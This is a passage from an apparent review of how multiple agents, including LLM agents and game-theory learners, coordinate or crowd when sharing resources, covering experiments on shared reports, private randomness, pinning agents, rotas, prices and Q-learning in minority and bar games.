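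Telling agents to choose "at random and independently of the other agents" only partly helped. When the agents shared an identifier, 61 percent of Sol's groups and 69 percent of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18 and 40 percent expected from independent choices. When agents received the instruction but no identifier, Sol took part 3 percent of the time and Gemini never did. Giving each agent a private random number worked much better. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and Luna took part if their number was below one third and stayed out otherwise.

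Luna followed its numbers perfectly in this task but hardly used them in the two-server test. Only the participation prompt gave a target share to compare the number with. Luna also ran without step-by-step reasoning in the server test. Either difference could explain the gap.

These results also weaken the case for mixing models from different suppliers. Given the same identifiers, Sol and Google's Gemini models made the same decision 91 to 95 percent of the time, compared with about 53 percent if they had chosen independently. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups, but models from two companies could behave much like copies of one model if they read the same shared record.

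### The wording and layout of a shared report

In the server experiments, the layout of the status report also affected how heavily agents crowded onto one server. With a compact report, Luna sent 74 percent of requests to A and completed 7.33 jobs, close to the best possible for independent agents. With a longer report that listed the same capacities but added a timestamp for each server and a repeated copy of the data, Luna sent 98 percent to A and completed 6.17 jobs.

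Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, studied this effect in a simpler setting. They placed 17 agents on a circle. In each of 100 steps, every agent read a description of where the others were and chose to move forward, move back or stay. Nobody told them to gather. The description was either a summary made up of six numbers or a histogram showing how many agents were in each of 24 sections of the circle.

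Agents running GPT-5.4 mini gathered at one point in all 12 runs when shown the summary and in none when shown a histogram. At the larger of two step sizes, Claude agents gathered in every run with a histogram and in none with the summary. GPT's choices differed much more often between two histograms with the same data but different labels than between repeats of an identical prompt.

The circle has no capacity limit, so the experiment doesn't show which format would reduce overload. But the reversal between GPT and Claude means that a format chosen to keep one model's agents apart may pull another model's agents together. Changing a dashboard's layout or switching models is therefore a reason to retest the whole group.

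### Warning only some of the agents

Ezaki and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini act as drivers who chose between two identical roads each day, and varied what the drivers read before choosing. A trip takes $20+80x$ minutes on a road used by a share $x$ of the drivers. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, and if each driver flipped a coin, the average would be 60.8 minutes.

| What agents read each day, besides their own history | Average trip |
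|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The tip, with a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes |

When agents had nothing to read, almost all of them changed roads every day, so the crowd swung back and forth like the one in the Boolean game. With the warning, most agents stayed on the crowded road because they expected the others to move to the emptier one. At a typical split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching, but only about 7 percent switched on any given day. None of the ten groups escaped this crowding within 100 rounds.

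The warning worked well, however, when only some agents received it. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes if all agents read the travel times, 65 if five of them received the tip and warning instead, 69 if ten did and 95 if all did. Agents who read travel times chose yesterday's less crowded road about 70 percent of the time, and agents with the warning did so about 4 percent of the time. If a share $w$ receives the warning, the two habits balance when

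$$0.70(1-w)+0.04w=0.5,$$

which gives $w\approx0.3$. The remedy is to send different messages to different agents, in proportions that fit how they respond.

Those proportions differ for other models. The warning added only 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning on avoided the empty road less and averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning level got stuck even with the tip alone, at 92 minutes, which is as bad as another model's result with the worst message.

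Groups of 20 people stayed near 62 minutes with or without the warning. Individuals differed far more than the agents did: some regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it. This is probably why the groups balanced, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so the agents' uniformity would have given their owners longer trips.

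### Choosing which agents can watch each other

Agents can also receive different information if each one watches a different set of others. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested this with ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in six games of 20 rounds. Every agent always learned the group's overall result, and each added link let one agent also see another's past choices.

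One of the games is a version of the bar problem, in which going to the bar pays 10 if at most six agents go and −2 if seven or more do, and staying home pays 1. The score is the sum of all payoffs over 20 rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less. The score was 192 with no links, 196 with 25 links placed at random, 154 with 70 and 125 with all 90 possible links. More information about individual agents either made crowding worse or had no effect.

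The arrangement of links also mattered. With 40 links, a network in which most agents watch a few well-connected ones scored 163, while a "barbell" of two clusters joined by a bridge scored 110. Ilami and Heydari suggest that the agents in each cluster settle into their own bad habits, but they tested only four arrangements, which differ in several ways at once. The result is also hard to reconcile with the server experiments, since agents that watch the same few others share more information and so might crowd more.

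A larger problem is that none of these networks worked well. Ten agents who stayed home every round would score 128, and perfect coordination would score about 821. Cutting links helped this model, but ten agents each flipping a fair coin would have scored about 510, more than twice the best score of any network. The prompt told agents that going to the bar was usually the better choice, which may have encouraged crowding.

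### Which change helps which agents

For programs that follow fixed rules, the choice of two is the safest default. A designer needs to know roughly how old the load information is, because comparing more than two options helps only when that information is fresh.

Language-model agents need to be tested for whether they use private information at all. Ezaki and colleagues' comparison, which takes only a few hundred calls to repeat, gives groups the same numbers once in common and once separately, and counts the jobs they complete. If groups complete more jobs with separate numbers, as with Sol and Gemini, giving each agent a fresh number in each round may be enough. If they do equally badly both ways, as with Haiku, the prompt has to state a complete rule for using the number. A model like Luna without reasoning may not follow the rule, so ordinary code should draw the number and make the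 choice.

The code that supplies the numbers should not rely on the agents' identifiers, because agents may have the same identifier or identifiers that begin with the same timestamp. It should also use odds that match the servers' capacities.

Agents that randomize privately can do as well as agents that choose independently, but not as well as agents that coordinate. For nine agents the difference is 0.6 of eight jobs, which may justify assigning roles. As a share of all jobs, the difference shrinks quickly in larger systems. With 800 agents and room for 600 on one server and 200 on the other, independent choices at the right odds would leave about ten jobs unserved on average, or just over 1 percent. If all 800 agents chose the larger server, 200 jobs would go unserved. That is a quarter of the total, the same share as in a group of eight.

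## Fixing, assigning or charging for agents' choices

Private random numbers and varied messages leave every agent free to choose. A designer with more control can fix some agents' choices, assign a place to every agent, or charge for the crowded resource.

### Holding a few agents still

Zhang and colleagues (2013) tried to stop the swings in the Boolean game by pinning some agents, half to each resource. Each free agent kept doing the opposite of what a randomly picked neighbour last did.

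Suppose the pinned agents are a random share $\rho$ of the population, and $x_t$ is the share of all agents on resource A in round $t$. A free agent goes to A with probability $1-x_t$, as before. But only a share $1-\rho$ of the agents is free, and the pinned agents add $\rho/2$ to A whatever happens, so the expected share in the next round is

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\rho)(1-x_t)+\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_{t+1}-\tfrac12=-(1-\rho)\left(x_t-\tfrac12\right).$$

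The imbalance still changes sides every round, but it shrinks by a fraction $\rho$ each time. It halves in 69 rounds with 1 percent of agents pinned, and in seven rounds with 10 percent pinned.

Pinning the best-connected agents damps the swings faster than pinning random ones, because more free agents watch them. In a scale-free network with degree exponent 3, the number of agents with $k$ links falls as $1/k^3$, and the best-connected share $\rho$ of agents holds a share $\sqrt\rho$ of all link ends. The imbalance then shrinks by a fraction $\sqrt\rho$ per round, so pinning the six best-connected of 600 agents works as quickly as pinning 60 at random.

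Chance keeps creating new imbalances, so the swings never vanish entirely. Setting the damping against the random variation that free agents add each round gives the relative volatility at which 600 agents settle:

| Share pinned | Pinned at random | Best-connected pinned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 600 |
| 1% | 46 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few pinned agents. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, pinning 1 percent of the agents was enough to end the full swings.

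Letting agents rest may be even more efficient than pinning them. When a random 10 percent of agents repeat their last choice each round, the imbalance shrinks twice as fast as when 10 percent are pinned at random. Resting agents stay on the side the crowd is leaving, whereas pinned agents are split evenly between the sides. However, resting requires every agent to follow the rule, while pinning requires control of only the pinned agents.

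Pinning works in this model because the free agents watch the pinned ones. It would help much less if the free agents all read the same load report and reacted alike. If 10 percent of agents are pinned evenly across the resources and the other 90 percent all move together, relative volatility is still 81 percent of its maximum.

### Where to put the pinned agents

A designer may not be able to divide the pinned agents evenly, for example if all the volunteers want the same road. In *Controlling herding in minority game systems*, Zhang and colleagues analyzed uneven pinning using their split of the variance into fluctuation and steady offset.

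Let $\eta$ be the share of pinned agents held on A, and $P$ the probability that a neighbour picked by a free agent is pinned. With equal capacities, the average share of agents on A differs from one half by

$$\left(\eta-\tfrac12\right)\frac{2\rho-P}{2-P}.$$

This is zero if the pinned agents are divided evenly, however many there are. With unequal capacities, the matching rule is to divide them in proportion to capacity. The offset is also zero if $P=2\rho$, even when every pinned agent is on the same side. When the best-connected agents are pinned in a network with exponent 3, $P=\sqrt\rho$, so the condition is

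$$\sqrt\rho=2\rho,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad\rho=\tfrac14 .$$

In a system of 1,000 agents choosing between A and B, the 250 best-connected agents are pinned to A. Half of the neighbours that free agents look at are therefore pinned to A, which pushes the free agents towards B. Of the 750 free agents, 250 choose A and 500 choose B, so A and B each get 500 agents. With only ten agents pinned to A, the free agents overreact, and A gets 479. With 500 pinned, the free agents can't fully offset them, and A gets 613.

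In simulations with 1,001 agents, the variance was lowest with about 40 percent pinned, not the 25 percent predicted by the theory. As the average number of links rose from 6 to 40, the best share fell towards the predicted value. The formula assumes that free agents' neighbours are a fair sample of all link ends, which is not true in sparse networks. If a network grows by linking each new agent to existing ones, as in the 2013 paper, two agents with the minimum number of links can never be neighbours, because the older one would have gained a link when the newer one joined. Poorly connected agents are therefore mostly linked to well-connected ones. In such a network with an average of six links per agent, the best-connected 40 percent make up about 83 percent of the free agents' neighbours. This is close to the 80 percent needed for balance, whereas the square-root formula gives only 63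 percent. The difference probably explains most of the gap between the simulations and the theory.

When capacities are equal, such a balancing share exists only if the best-connected agents have more than twice the average number of links. This rules out regular grids and networks in which everyone sees everyone. Pinning agents at random also fails, because then $P=\rho$, and any surplus of pinned agents on one side crowds that side.

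One-sided pinning is sensitive to errors, so it is a poor choice if an even division is possible. In a well-mixed population of 1,000, pinning 40 percent to A when the right share is 25 percent puts 61 too many agents there, and this excess alone contributes 15 to relative volatility. Dividing the same 400 agents evenly would bring relative volatility down to about 0.7.

### Finding and paying the pinned agents

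To pin the best-connected agents directly, a designer has to know who watches whom. Zhang and colleagues suggest a method borrowed from vaccination that avoids this, in which the designer picks agents at random and pins one acquaintance of each. Well-connected agents are acquaintances of many others, so this method often selects them without a map of the network.

They also expect pinned agents to need compensation, at a cost proportional to their number. In their model, though, pinned agents do better than free ones. An agent pinned to one of two equal roads is on the emptier one about half the time. When 1 percent of 600 agents are pinned at random, the free agents win only about 39 percent of rounds because they keep moving into the next crowd. The free agents don't discover this because they follow a fixed rule and never compare payoffs. Compensation matters more if an agent has its own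 reasons to prefer one resource, or if its assigned resource is usually the worse one.

### A rota for every agent

The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem is named after cheap lunch places where labourers had no time to try a second one if the first was full. *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2010) describes $N$ agents who choose among $N$ restaurants at the same moment every day. Each restaurant serves one meal a day. If several agents choose the same restaurant, one picked at random eats and the others go hungry.

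If $N$ agents choose at random among $N$ restaurants, a given restaurant stays empty with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1/e$, or 37 percent. About 63 percent of restaurants are therefore used, and the same share of agents eat. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) puts the share who eat at 37 percent because in its version nobody eats at a restaurant with more than one visitor, so results under the two rules are not directly comparable.

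A rota fills every place and feeds every agent from the first day. A coordinator puts the agents in a queue, sends each to the restaurant whose number matches its position, and moves everyone along by one restaurant each day. Over $N$ days, every agent eats once at the best restaurant and once at the worst. The coordinator needs a current list of agents and restaurants and has to revise it whenever one joins, leaves or fails.

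Assigning work to servers of different speeds takes more information, because the coordinator needs to know both the speeds and the total demand to find the split with the lowest average delay. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (2026) derives this split. A server of speed $\mu$ gets a load of $\mu-t\sqrt{\mu}$, or nothing if this is negative, with $t$ set so that the loads add up to total demand. For servers with speeds 9 and 4 and a demand of 8, $t=1$ and the loads are 6 and 2. Dividing the work in proportion to speed would give the slower server about 2.5. If demand falls to 3, the slower server should get nothing.

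### Filling the places without a coordinator

Several rules that agents can follow on their own fill more places than random choice, but one obvious rule fills fewer.

| Rule | Places filled | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random among the places that were empty yesterday | 46% | – |
| Choose at random among all places | 63% | 0 |
| Return with probability 1/(yesterday's crowd there), otherwise go elsewhere at random | 80% | Under 10 |
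| The same, but whoever ate yesterday always returns | 100% | About 2.7 × N |
| Whoever ate moves up one rank; whoever didn't stays | 100% | At most N |
| Coordinator's rota | 100% | 0 |

Agents who choose only among places that were empty yesterday do worse than agents with no information. If 46 percent of the places were full yesterday, everyone now chooses among the other 54 percent, so there are almost two agents per place. About 84 percent of those places fill, which is again 46 percent of the total.

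The rule in the third row avoids this because an agent who was alone stays, and on average one agent stays at each crowded place. In *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence*, Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti (2023) found that it settles in about eight days for any population from 100 to 51,200. They also tested a variant in which any agent who ate always returns to the same place. This eventually fills every place, but takes longer as the population grows. With 1,600 agents it takes about 4,350 days, or twelve years. Programs choosing a server every second would need about 72 minutes.

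Biswas and colleagues conclude that rules based on one day's memory probably can't fill more than about 80 percent of places in a time that doesn't grow with $N$. That looks too pessimistic, because nearly all the waiting is for the last few places. When a share $v$ of the places is empty, the same share of agents goes without a place. Roughly half of these agents move each day, and a share $v$ of those who move finds an empty place, so $v$ falls by about $v^2/2$ a day. If 37 percent of places are empty at the start, 13 percent are empty after ten days and 1 percent after about 200, whatever the population. A designer who can accept 99 percent of places being filled doesn't need a coordinator, though agents who hold the best places will keep them.

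Ghosh and colleagues' rule in the fifth row produces the rota itself. Suppose three agents all start at restaurant 3. On the first day, one eats and moves up to restaurant 2. On the second day, the agent at 2 moves to 1, and one of the two left at 3 eats and moves to 2. On the third day, each has its own restaurant, and from then on they rotate, with the agent at restaurant 1 going back to restaurant 3. An agent who looks only one day ahead has no reason to leave the best restaurant for the worst, so the rule works only if agents commit to it.

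In these models every agent can go anywhere. In *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games* (Vemula and Biswas, 2025), each agent can use only two of 101 places, and different agents have different pairs. An agent in a place with $n$ others leaves for a less crowded alternative holding $m$ with probability $(n-m)/2n$. If 60 agents were in one place and 40 in the other, about ten would move, leaving about 50 in each. But agents in many other places also have the emptier place as their alternative, and they may all move there at once.

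Agents did best when they knew only how crowded their alternative had been on their last visit. These memories dated from different times, so fewer agents moved to the same place together, much as tasks in Mitzenmacher's simulations were less likely to crowd together when load reports differed in age. The variance in the number of agents per place fell slightly as the average rose, whereas under random choice it rises in proportion to the average. However, agents took longer to settle in larger populations, and they stopped moving before they were evenly spread. Some stayed in crowded places because they remembered an alternative that had been worse long ago.

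### When only some agents join the plan

A coordinator may control only part of the population. Harlalka, Belmonte and Griffin (2023), in *Stability of Dining Clubs in the Kolkata Paise Problem*, study a club whose members never choose the same restaurant as one another, while everyone else chooses at random. Their formulas for a large population give:

| Share of agents in the club | Members who eat | Outsiders who eat | Places filled |
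|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 63% | 63% |
| 50% | 79% | 61% | 70% |
| 90% | 95% | 53% | 91% |

Members always do better than outsiders, so agents have a reason to join whatever the group's size. The system as a whole gains little until most agents have joined. When half the population joins, the share of filled places rises by only seven percentage points.

Members can also share food with fellow members whom outsiders crowd out. If all hungry outsiders can pass as members and take a share, the club must start with more than about 58 percent of the population to grow, and below that it collapses.

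Competition between clubs also wastes capacity. *Multi-Group Dynamics with Tolerant Switching in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Harlalka and Griffin, 2025) gives a formula for the share of places filled when there are two clubs. If each has half the population, 75 percent of places fill. Two companies that each schedule their own agents perfectly on the same servers could therefore leave a quarter of the capacity idle. In simulations with 100 or 200 agents, one club usually absorbed the other, because agents moved to the club whose members ate more often. The population stayed split between the clubs if agents tolerated a gap of more than about 18 percentage points in how often they ate.

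### Agents that work out their own roles

Without assignment, agents have to make different choices from one another. Assignment only requires them to agree on who gets what, provided they can tell one another apart, and copies of one model are often good at agreeing. In the single-round games of Sinishaw and colleagues, copies did best when success required matching actions.

In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), agents on a grid shared one description of the map and ranked the goals they wanted to reach. When several wanted the same goal, each separately named the agent that should have it. With five of the seven models tested, the agents agreed on more than 90 percent of conflicts at the first attempt. With the two Gemma 4 models, the group took at most 0.6 more steps on average than under the best possible assignment.

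Agents can also use a shared record of past rounds to assign roles. *MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) proposes a game in which five players each choose one of four buttons, and a player wins only by choosing a button that nobody else chose, so at most three can win. If players rank themselves by past wins, the three who have won least can each take their own button while the other two share the fourth and lose. If the three who have won most get their own buttons instead, there are just as many winners, but the same two players lose every time. Both schemes work only if all players see the same record and break ties the same way. Five language models from around the start of 2025 failed when tested on this game, and two of them didn't even recommend choices that gave the most winners.

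Talking can replace a shared record if agents talk for long enough. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) seated five agents in a ring with one fork between each pair. Each agent needed both neighbouring forks to eat, so if all of them picked up the fork on their left, nobody could eat. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 90 percent of runs got stuck, against 13 percent for agents acting at random. One exchange of messages before each move only lowered this to 87 percent, but three exchanges lowered it to zero in 20 runs. A prompt telling even-numbered agents to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left also lowered it to zero, and takes far less computation than talking. Getting stuck over forks isn't the same as overloading a server, but in both cases identical agents need a way to act differently.

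### Charging for the crowded resource

Agents that can't be assigned places may still respond to a price. Charging is most justified when each agent's own interest leads it into the crowd. *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2026) proves that if agents who collide all get nothing, selfish choice can be worse than central assignment by an arbitrarily large factor.

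In an example based on its payoff formula, ten agents share two radio channels, and each has something to send half the time. A message that gets through is worth 1 on the good channel and 0.001 on the bad one. All ten choose the good channel, because even with nine others there, a message gets through once in 512 tries on average. That gives it an expected value of about 0.002, compared with at most 0.001 on the bad channel. A message gets through in only about 1 percent of rounds, compared with 50 percent if one agent had the good channel to itself.

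An entry charge can prevent overcrowding at Arthur's bar. Suppose going is worth $60-n$ units to each person when $n$ people are there, and staying home is worth zero. With free entry, about 60 people come and gain nothing. The total gain is $n(60-n)$, which peaks at 900 when $n=30$. An entry charge of 30 units reduces attendance to 30, because a visit is then worth exactly what it costs. The bar collects all 900 units, so the customers are no better off than with free entry unless it returns some of the money.

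Polenakis and colleagues model a bar that sets its own price and learns from the results. They warn that a profit-seeking bar may charge too much and keep out people whom it would be efficient to admit. This warning applies when customers value the bar differently, but in their own model all customers are alike, so the problem shouldn't arise once behaviour settles. Customers come until a visit is worth only its price, so the bar's profit equals the total gain and the same price maximises both. The paper offers no simulation or data, and it doesn't prove that prices and attendance ever settle.

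Their account is more useful on what a price-setter has to learn. The bar sees total attendance and revenue, but not how much customers dislike crowds or how strongly they react to price. It has to infer both by changing the price and watching how customers respond, while they are also learning and changing their reactions.

Misjudging how customers respond to a price can recreate the swings that the price was meant to stop. Suppose a bar with room for 60 has 80 customers, and each extra euro keeps ten of them away. An owner who knows this raises the price by €2, and 60 come next week. An owner who thinks a euro keeps only five away raises it by €4, and 40 come. The following week the owner cuts the price by €4, 80 come back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If the owner's estimate is lower still, the swings grow. Smaller price changes reduce this risk but take longer to bring attendance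 to 60.

Even the right price controls only average attendance. Suppose a venue has 60 places and 100 identical customers who are indifferent at the posted price. If each comes with probability 0.6, more than 60 turn up in nearly half of all weeks. Raising the price until each comes with probability 0.5 reduces overcrowding to under 2 percent of weeks but leaves about ten places empty on average. Selling 60 tickets one at a time avoids both problems, because each buyer learns whether any are left before deciding. This requires a single count of tickets that every buyer can trust, which is most of what a coordinator provides.

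## Letting agents learn to spread out

A rota, a price and a count of tickets all need someone to run them. Agents might instead use their own wins and losses to learn to spread out. Several groups of physicists have tested this by giving players of the minority game a standard learning method. In one group's simulations, herding kept coming back, although the group claimed that learning eliminates it. Later models do much better.

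### How Q-learning works

In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in and a column for each action. Each entry estimates the total immediate and future reward from taking that action in that situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry in its current row, but occasionally explores by picking an action at random.

After each round, the agent corrects the one entry it has just used:

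$$Q_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}+\alpha\left(R+\gamma\,Q_{\text{next}}\right).$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the highest entry in the row where the agent ends up. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning meets minority game*, simulated 5,001 agents with $\alpha=0.9$, $\gamma=0.9$ and an exploration rate of 0.02, so about 100 agents chose at random in each round. An agent's situation was the side it was on last, so its table had four entries: stay on A, move from A to B, stay on B, and move from B to A. All entries started at zero, and the reward was 1 or 0.

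When an agent moves from A to B and collects a reward, its entry for that move becomes $0.1\times0+0.9\,(1+0.9\times0)=0.9$. If it then moves back to A and collects another reward, the entry for moving back becomes $0.9\,(1+0.9\times0.9)=1.63$, because the row for A now contains 0.9. If every move brings a reward, both entries climb towards $1/(1-0.9)=10$. If an agent stays on one side and collects a reward every second round, its entry for staying ends up alternating between 4.76 and 5.24.

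### Stayers and switchers

In the simulation, the agents sorted themselves into stayers, who keep to one side, and switchers, who change sides every round. Zhang and colleagues call the stayers "self-satisfied" and the switchers "speculative". If most switchers choose the same side in the same round, they crowd A in one round and B in the next, so attendance swings.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the switchers always win. Under the rules of the minority game, that can't be true of the larger group of switchers, because it makes its own side the crowded one. The contradiction arises because rewards in their model arrived one round late, as the same group mentions in a later paper, *Self organizing optimization and phase transition in reinforcement learning minority game system* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). In effect, the model rewards agents for choosing the side that won the previous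 round, so switchers are rewarded every time, even as they overcrowd that side.

Exploration shrinks the swings. Suppose a switcher stays put for one round by chance. It is now out of step with the others, reaching each side one round too late and collecting nothing. With the settings above, its entries for moving fall from 10 to below 8 within five rounds. The entry for staying has meanwhile jumped from near zero to about 8, because staying left the agent in a row that still held a 10. The agent therefore stays in the sixth round. It may try moving a few more times, always out of step, before it settles as a stayer.

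Zhang and colleagues estimate that a switcher has about a 1 percent chance of becoming a stayer each round, which is half the exploration rate. A stayer is eight times less likely to become a switcher. The swings therefore halve about every 70 rounds at first. When the researchers set exploration to zero, the two groups stopped changing and the swings continued at the same size.

### Why the swings come back

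The calm did not last. Every so often, large swings returned in a sudden burst, and the slow shrinking started again.

A burst begins when the same side wins twice in a row. While the winning side alternates, an agent that stays on one side collects a reward every second round. When the other side wins twice, the agent goes two rounds without a reward, and its entry for staying falls from 4.76 to 4.34. Many stayers probably have an entry for moving between those two numbers, because they stopped moving when that entry dropped just below the one for staying. These stayers therefore all start moving in the same round.

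As the swings shrink, one side becomes likely to win twice in a row. Suppose attendance on A swings around 2,520, slightly above the capacity of 2,500.5, because a few more stayers have settled there than on B. With swings of 50 agents, A holds 2,570 agents and then 2,470, so the winning side alternates. With swings of 15, A holds 2,535 and then 2,505, so it is crowded both times and B wins twice in a row. Chance can also produce a repeat win when the stayers have split evenly, because exploration shifts attendance by about $\sqrt{0.02\times5001}=10$ agents per round.

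The time between bursts varied and was longest when the midpoint of the swings lay close to capacity. Intervals with an even number of rounds, where attendance was on the same side of capacity at the start and end of the calm, were more common and typically longer than odd ones, where it had switched sides. Zhang and colleagues also solved equations for a population in which all agents share one table. Bursts in that population were larger and came at nearly regular intervals, so differences between agents' tables seem to make the bursts smaller.

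In the 2018 version of the paper, which also contains the warning about collapse, Zhang and colleagues wrote that learning could "effectively" eliminate herding. They repeated this in the abstract of the 2019 version, but acknowledged in the text that "herding also occurs" and claimed optimal performance only "to certain extent".

Neither version compares the agents with coin flips, which would be a demanding test. If 5,001 agents flip coins, attendance typically misses an even split by about 35. If a burst throws attendance off by 1,000 and the swings then shrink by 1 percent per round, they take more than 300 rounds to fall to 35. Because volatility is the average of the squared deviations, the calm after such a burst would have to last about 40,000 rounds before the learners beat coin flips on average.

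### Rewards that arrive on time

In their 2024 model, Zhang and colleagues gave 10,000 agents their rewards immediately, and the bursts disappeared. At very low exploration rates, the agents did better than coin flips. Fluctuations grew with exploration and, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, jumped when agents chose at random in about 23.5 percent of rounds. Above that rate, the population swung from side to side every round and did worse than coin flips unless choices were almost entirely random. The size of the swing was a fixed share of the population, so relative volatility rises in proportion to the number of agents.

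Near the jump, the outcome also depended on history, with the swings starting at one exploration rate when the researchers raised it slowly and stopping at a different one when they lowered it. The time the population spent in either state before switching grew exponentially with the number of agents. A small test population may therefore switch back and forth between calm and swings, while a large system with the same settings gets stuck in one of them. The best exploration rate depended on the starting values in the agents' tables.

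The bursting model may still be more realistic, since real systems often report results late. If each reward is labeled with the choice that earned it, an agent can update the entry for that choice even when the reward is delayed.

### Between habit and chance

In *Optimal coordination of resources*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave agents more information. Each of their 101 agents knew exactly how many had gone to the bar in the previous round, so its table had 102 rows, one for each possible attendance from 0 to 101. The learning rate was 0.1 and the discount factor was 0.9.

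These agents also explored differently. Instead of choosing at random in a fixed share of rounds, an agent goes to the bar with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q_{\text{go}}-Q_{\text{stay}})/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how often the agent picks an action other than the one its table rates highest. If the entries for two actions differ by 1, the agent picks the action with the lower entry 27 percent of the time at $\tau=1$, but only about once in 22,000 rounds at $\tau=0.1$.

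Zheng and colleagues discarded the first 50,000 rounds of each run and averaged the next 5,000. The table gives relative volatility, which is four times the value they plot.

| Temperature | Relative volatility | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | About 1 | Attendance often repeats in a fixed cycle |
| Up to 0.012 | Falls from about 1 to 0.01 | More and more runs reach an even split |
| 0.012 to 0.24 | 0.01 | 50 or 51 agents go in every round |
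| Above 0.24 | Rises, and exceeds 1 over part of the range | Worse than coin flips |
| Above about 5 | About 1 | Choices are nearly random |

At temperatures close to zero, an agent always picks the option whose entry is even slightly higher, and the population falls into a cycle. A cycle lasts only if every agent wins at least once in it. If an agent never wins, its preferences fade until it chooses differently, which can break up the cycle. In one run, cycles collapsed after about 1,800 and 3,700 rounds, and a stable six-round cycle was in place at round 48,000. About 30 percent of runs reached the even split with almost no exploration.

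At temperatures between 0.012 and 0.24, every run ended with fifty agents always going, fifty never going, and one switching back and forth. Whitehead's analysis of the bar problem had predicted this kind of sorting. The switching agent always loses, because whichever side it joins then has 51 agents. The other hundred each win half of the time, slightly more than the 46 percent they would win by flipping coins. The agents reached this state fastest at a temperature of about 0.034.

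Just above a temperature of 0.24, the even split forms but does not last. One settled agent acts against its table, others lose rewards they had been getting, and the split breaks down. At higher temperatures it never forms. The result is worse than coin flips because some agents still have strong preferences, which change only slowly. When those agents happen to favour the bar, attendance stays too high for a while, and the near-random choices of the other agents add further variation.

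The learning rate and discount factor mattered too. At a temperature of 0.1, the even split appeared when agents learned slowly and weighted future rewards heavily. Agents that learned fast and gave most weight to immediate rewards did worse than if they had chosen by coin flip. The useful range of temperatures was almost the same with 1,001 agents.

Zheng and colleagues consider the earlier model's fluctuations too large for it to be a convincing solution, and they suspect that its agents failed because each knew only its own last choice. Comparing the two models can't show whether they are right, because the models also differ in learning rate, how agents explore and when rewards arrive. In the 2024 model, the bursts ended without agents getting any more information about each other.

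Learning agents also need private randomness. All 101 tables start at zero and every agent sees the same attendance, so the tables differ only because the agents make separate random choices. If all agents used the same sequence of random numbers, they would make the same choice in every round, lose every time and never learn to spread out.

### Counting one's own weight

Q-learning avoids an error that agents make in the standard minority game. In the standard game, an agent awards points to strategies it did not use, as if it could have switched sides without affecting the result. Suppose 51 agents choose A and 50 choose B. B wins, so each agent on A concludes that it should have chosen B. But if one of them had switched, B would have had 51 agents and lost.

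Chakraborti and colleagues say the key to better learning is for agents to allow for their own effect on the outcome when they judge an option. Agents that do this can settle into an arrangement where one group always takes one side and the rest take the other. A Q-learning agent updates only the entry for the action it took, using the reward it received, and that reward already includes its own effect.

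Methods other than Q-learning can also reach the even split. Xie, Wang and colleagues report in *Global optimization of minority game by intelligent agents* that agents using simple trial and error reduce the fluctuations to the theoretical minimum in the long run.

### Mixing two kinds of learners

In *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) mixed Q-learners with classical agents, which play as in the standard minority game with two strategies each. Each of the 301 agents saw which side had won in each of the last three rounds. The Q-learners had a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration rate of 0.01.

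A purely classical population of this size has far too few histories per agent, and its relative volatility is about 13 according to the formula for random histories. A population of only Q-learners beat coin flips. The best result came from a mixture of about 73 percent classical agents and 27 percent Q-learners. With slightly more classical agents, volatility jumped.

The Q-learners divided into three groups. Two were about equally large and kept to opposite sides, so they cancelled each other out. Agents in the third group joined a side after it had won several rounds in a row, which investors call a momentum strategy. This kept either side from staying underused for long and offset the classical agents, who tended to choose the opposite side. The momentum agents earned less than the other Q-learners, because a side that had just won repeatedly was more likely to lose the next round once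 they joined it.

As the share of classical agents rose, more Q-learners joined the third group, until it included nearly all of them at the threshold. Beyond that, there were too few Q-learners to balance the classical crowd. A rough calculation gives a similar limit. The largest crowds in the standard game split 75 to 25, so the crowded side has more agents than the other by half the size of the group. If classical agents split this way, Q-learners who all take the other side can close the gap only if there are at least half as many of them as classical agents. Classical agents can therefore make up at most two thirds of the population.

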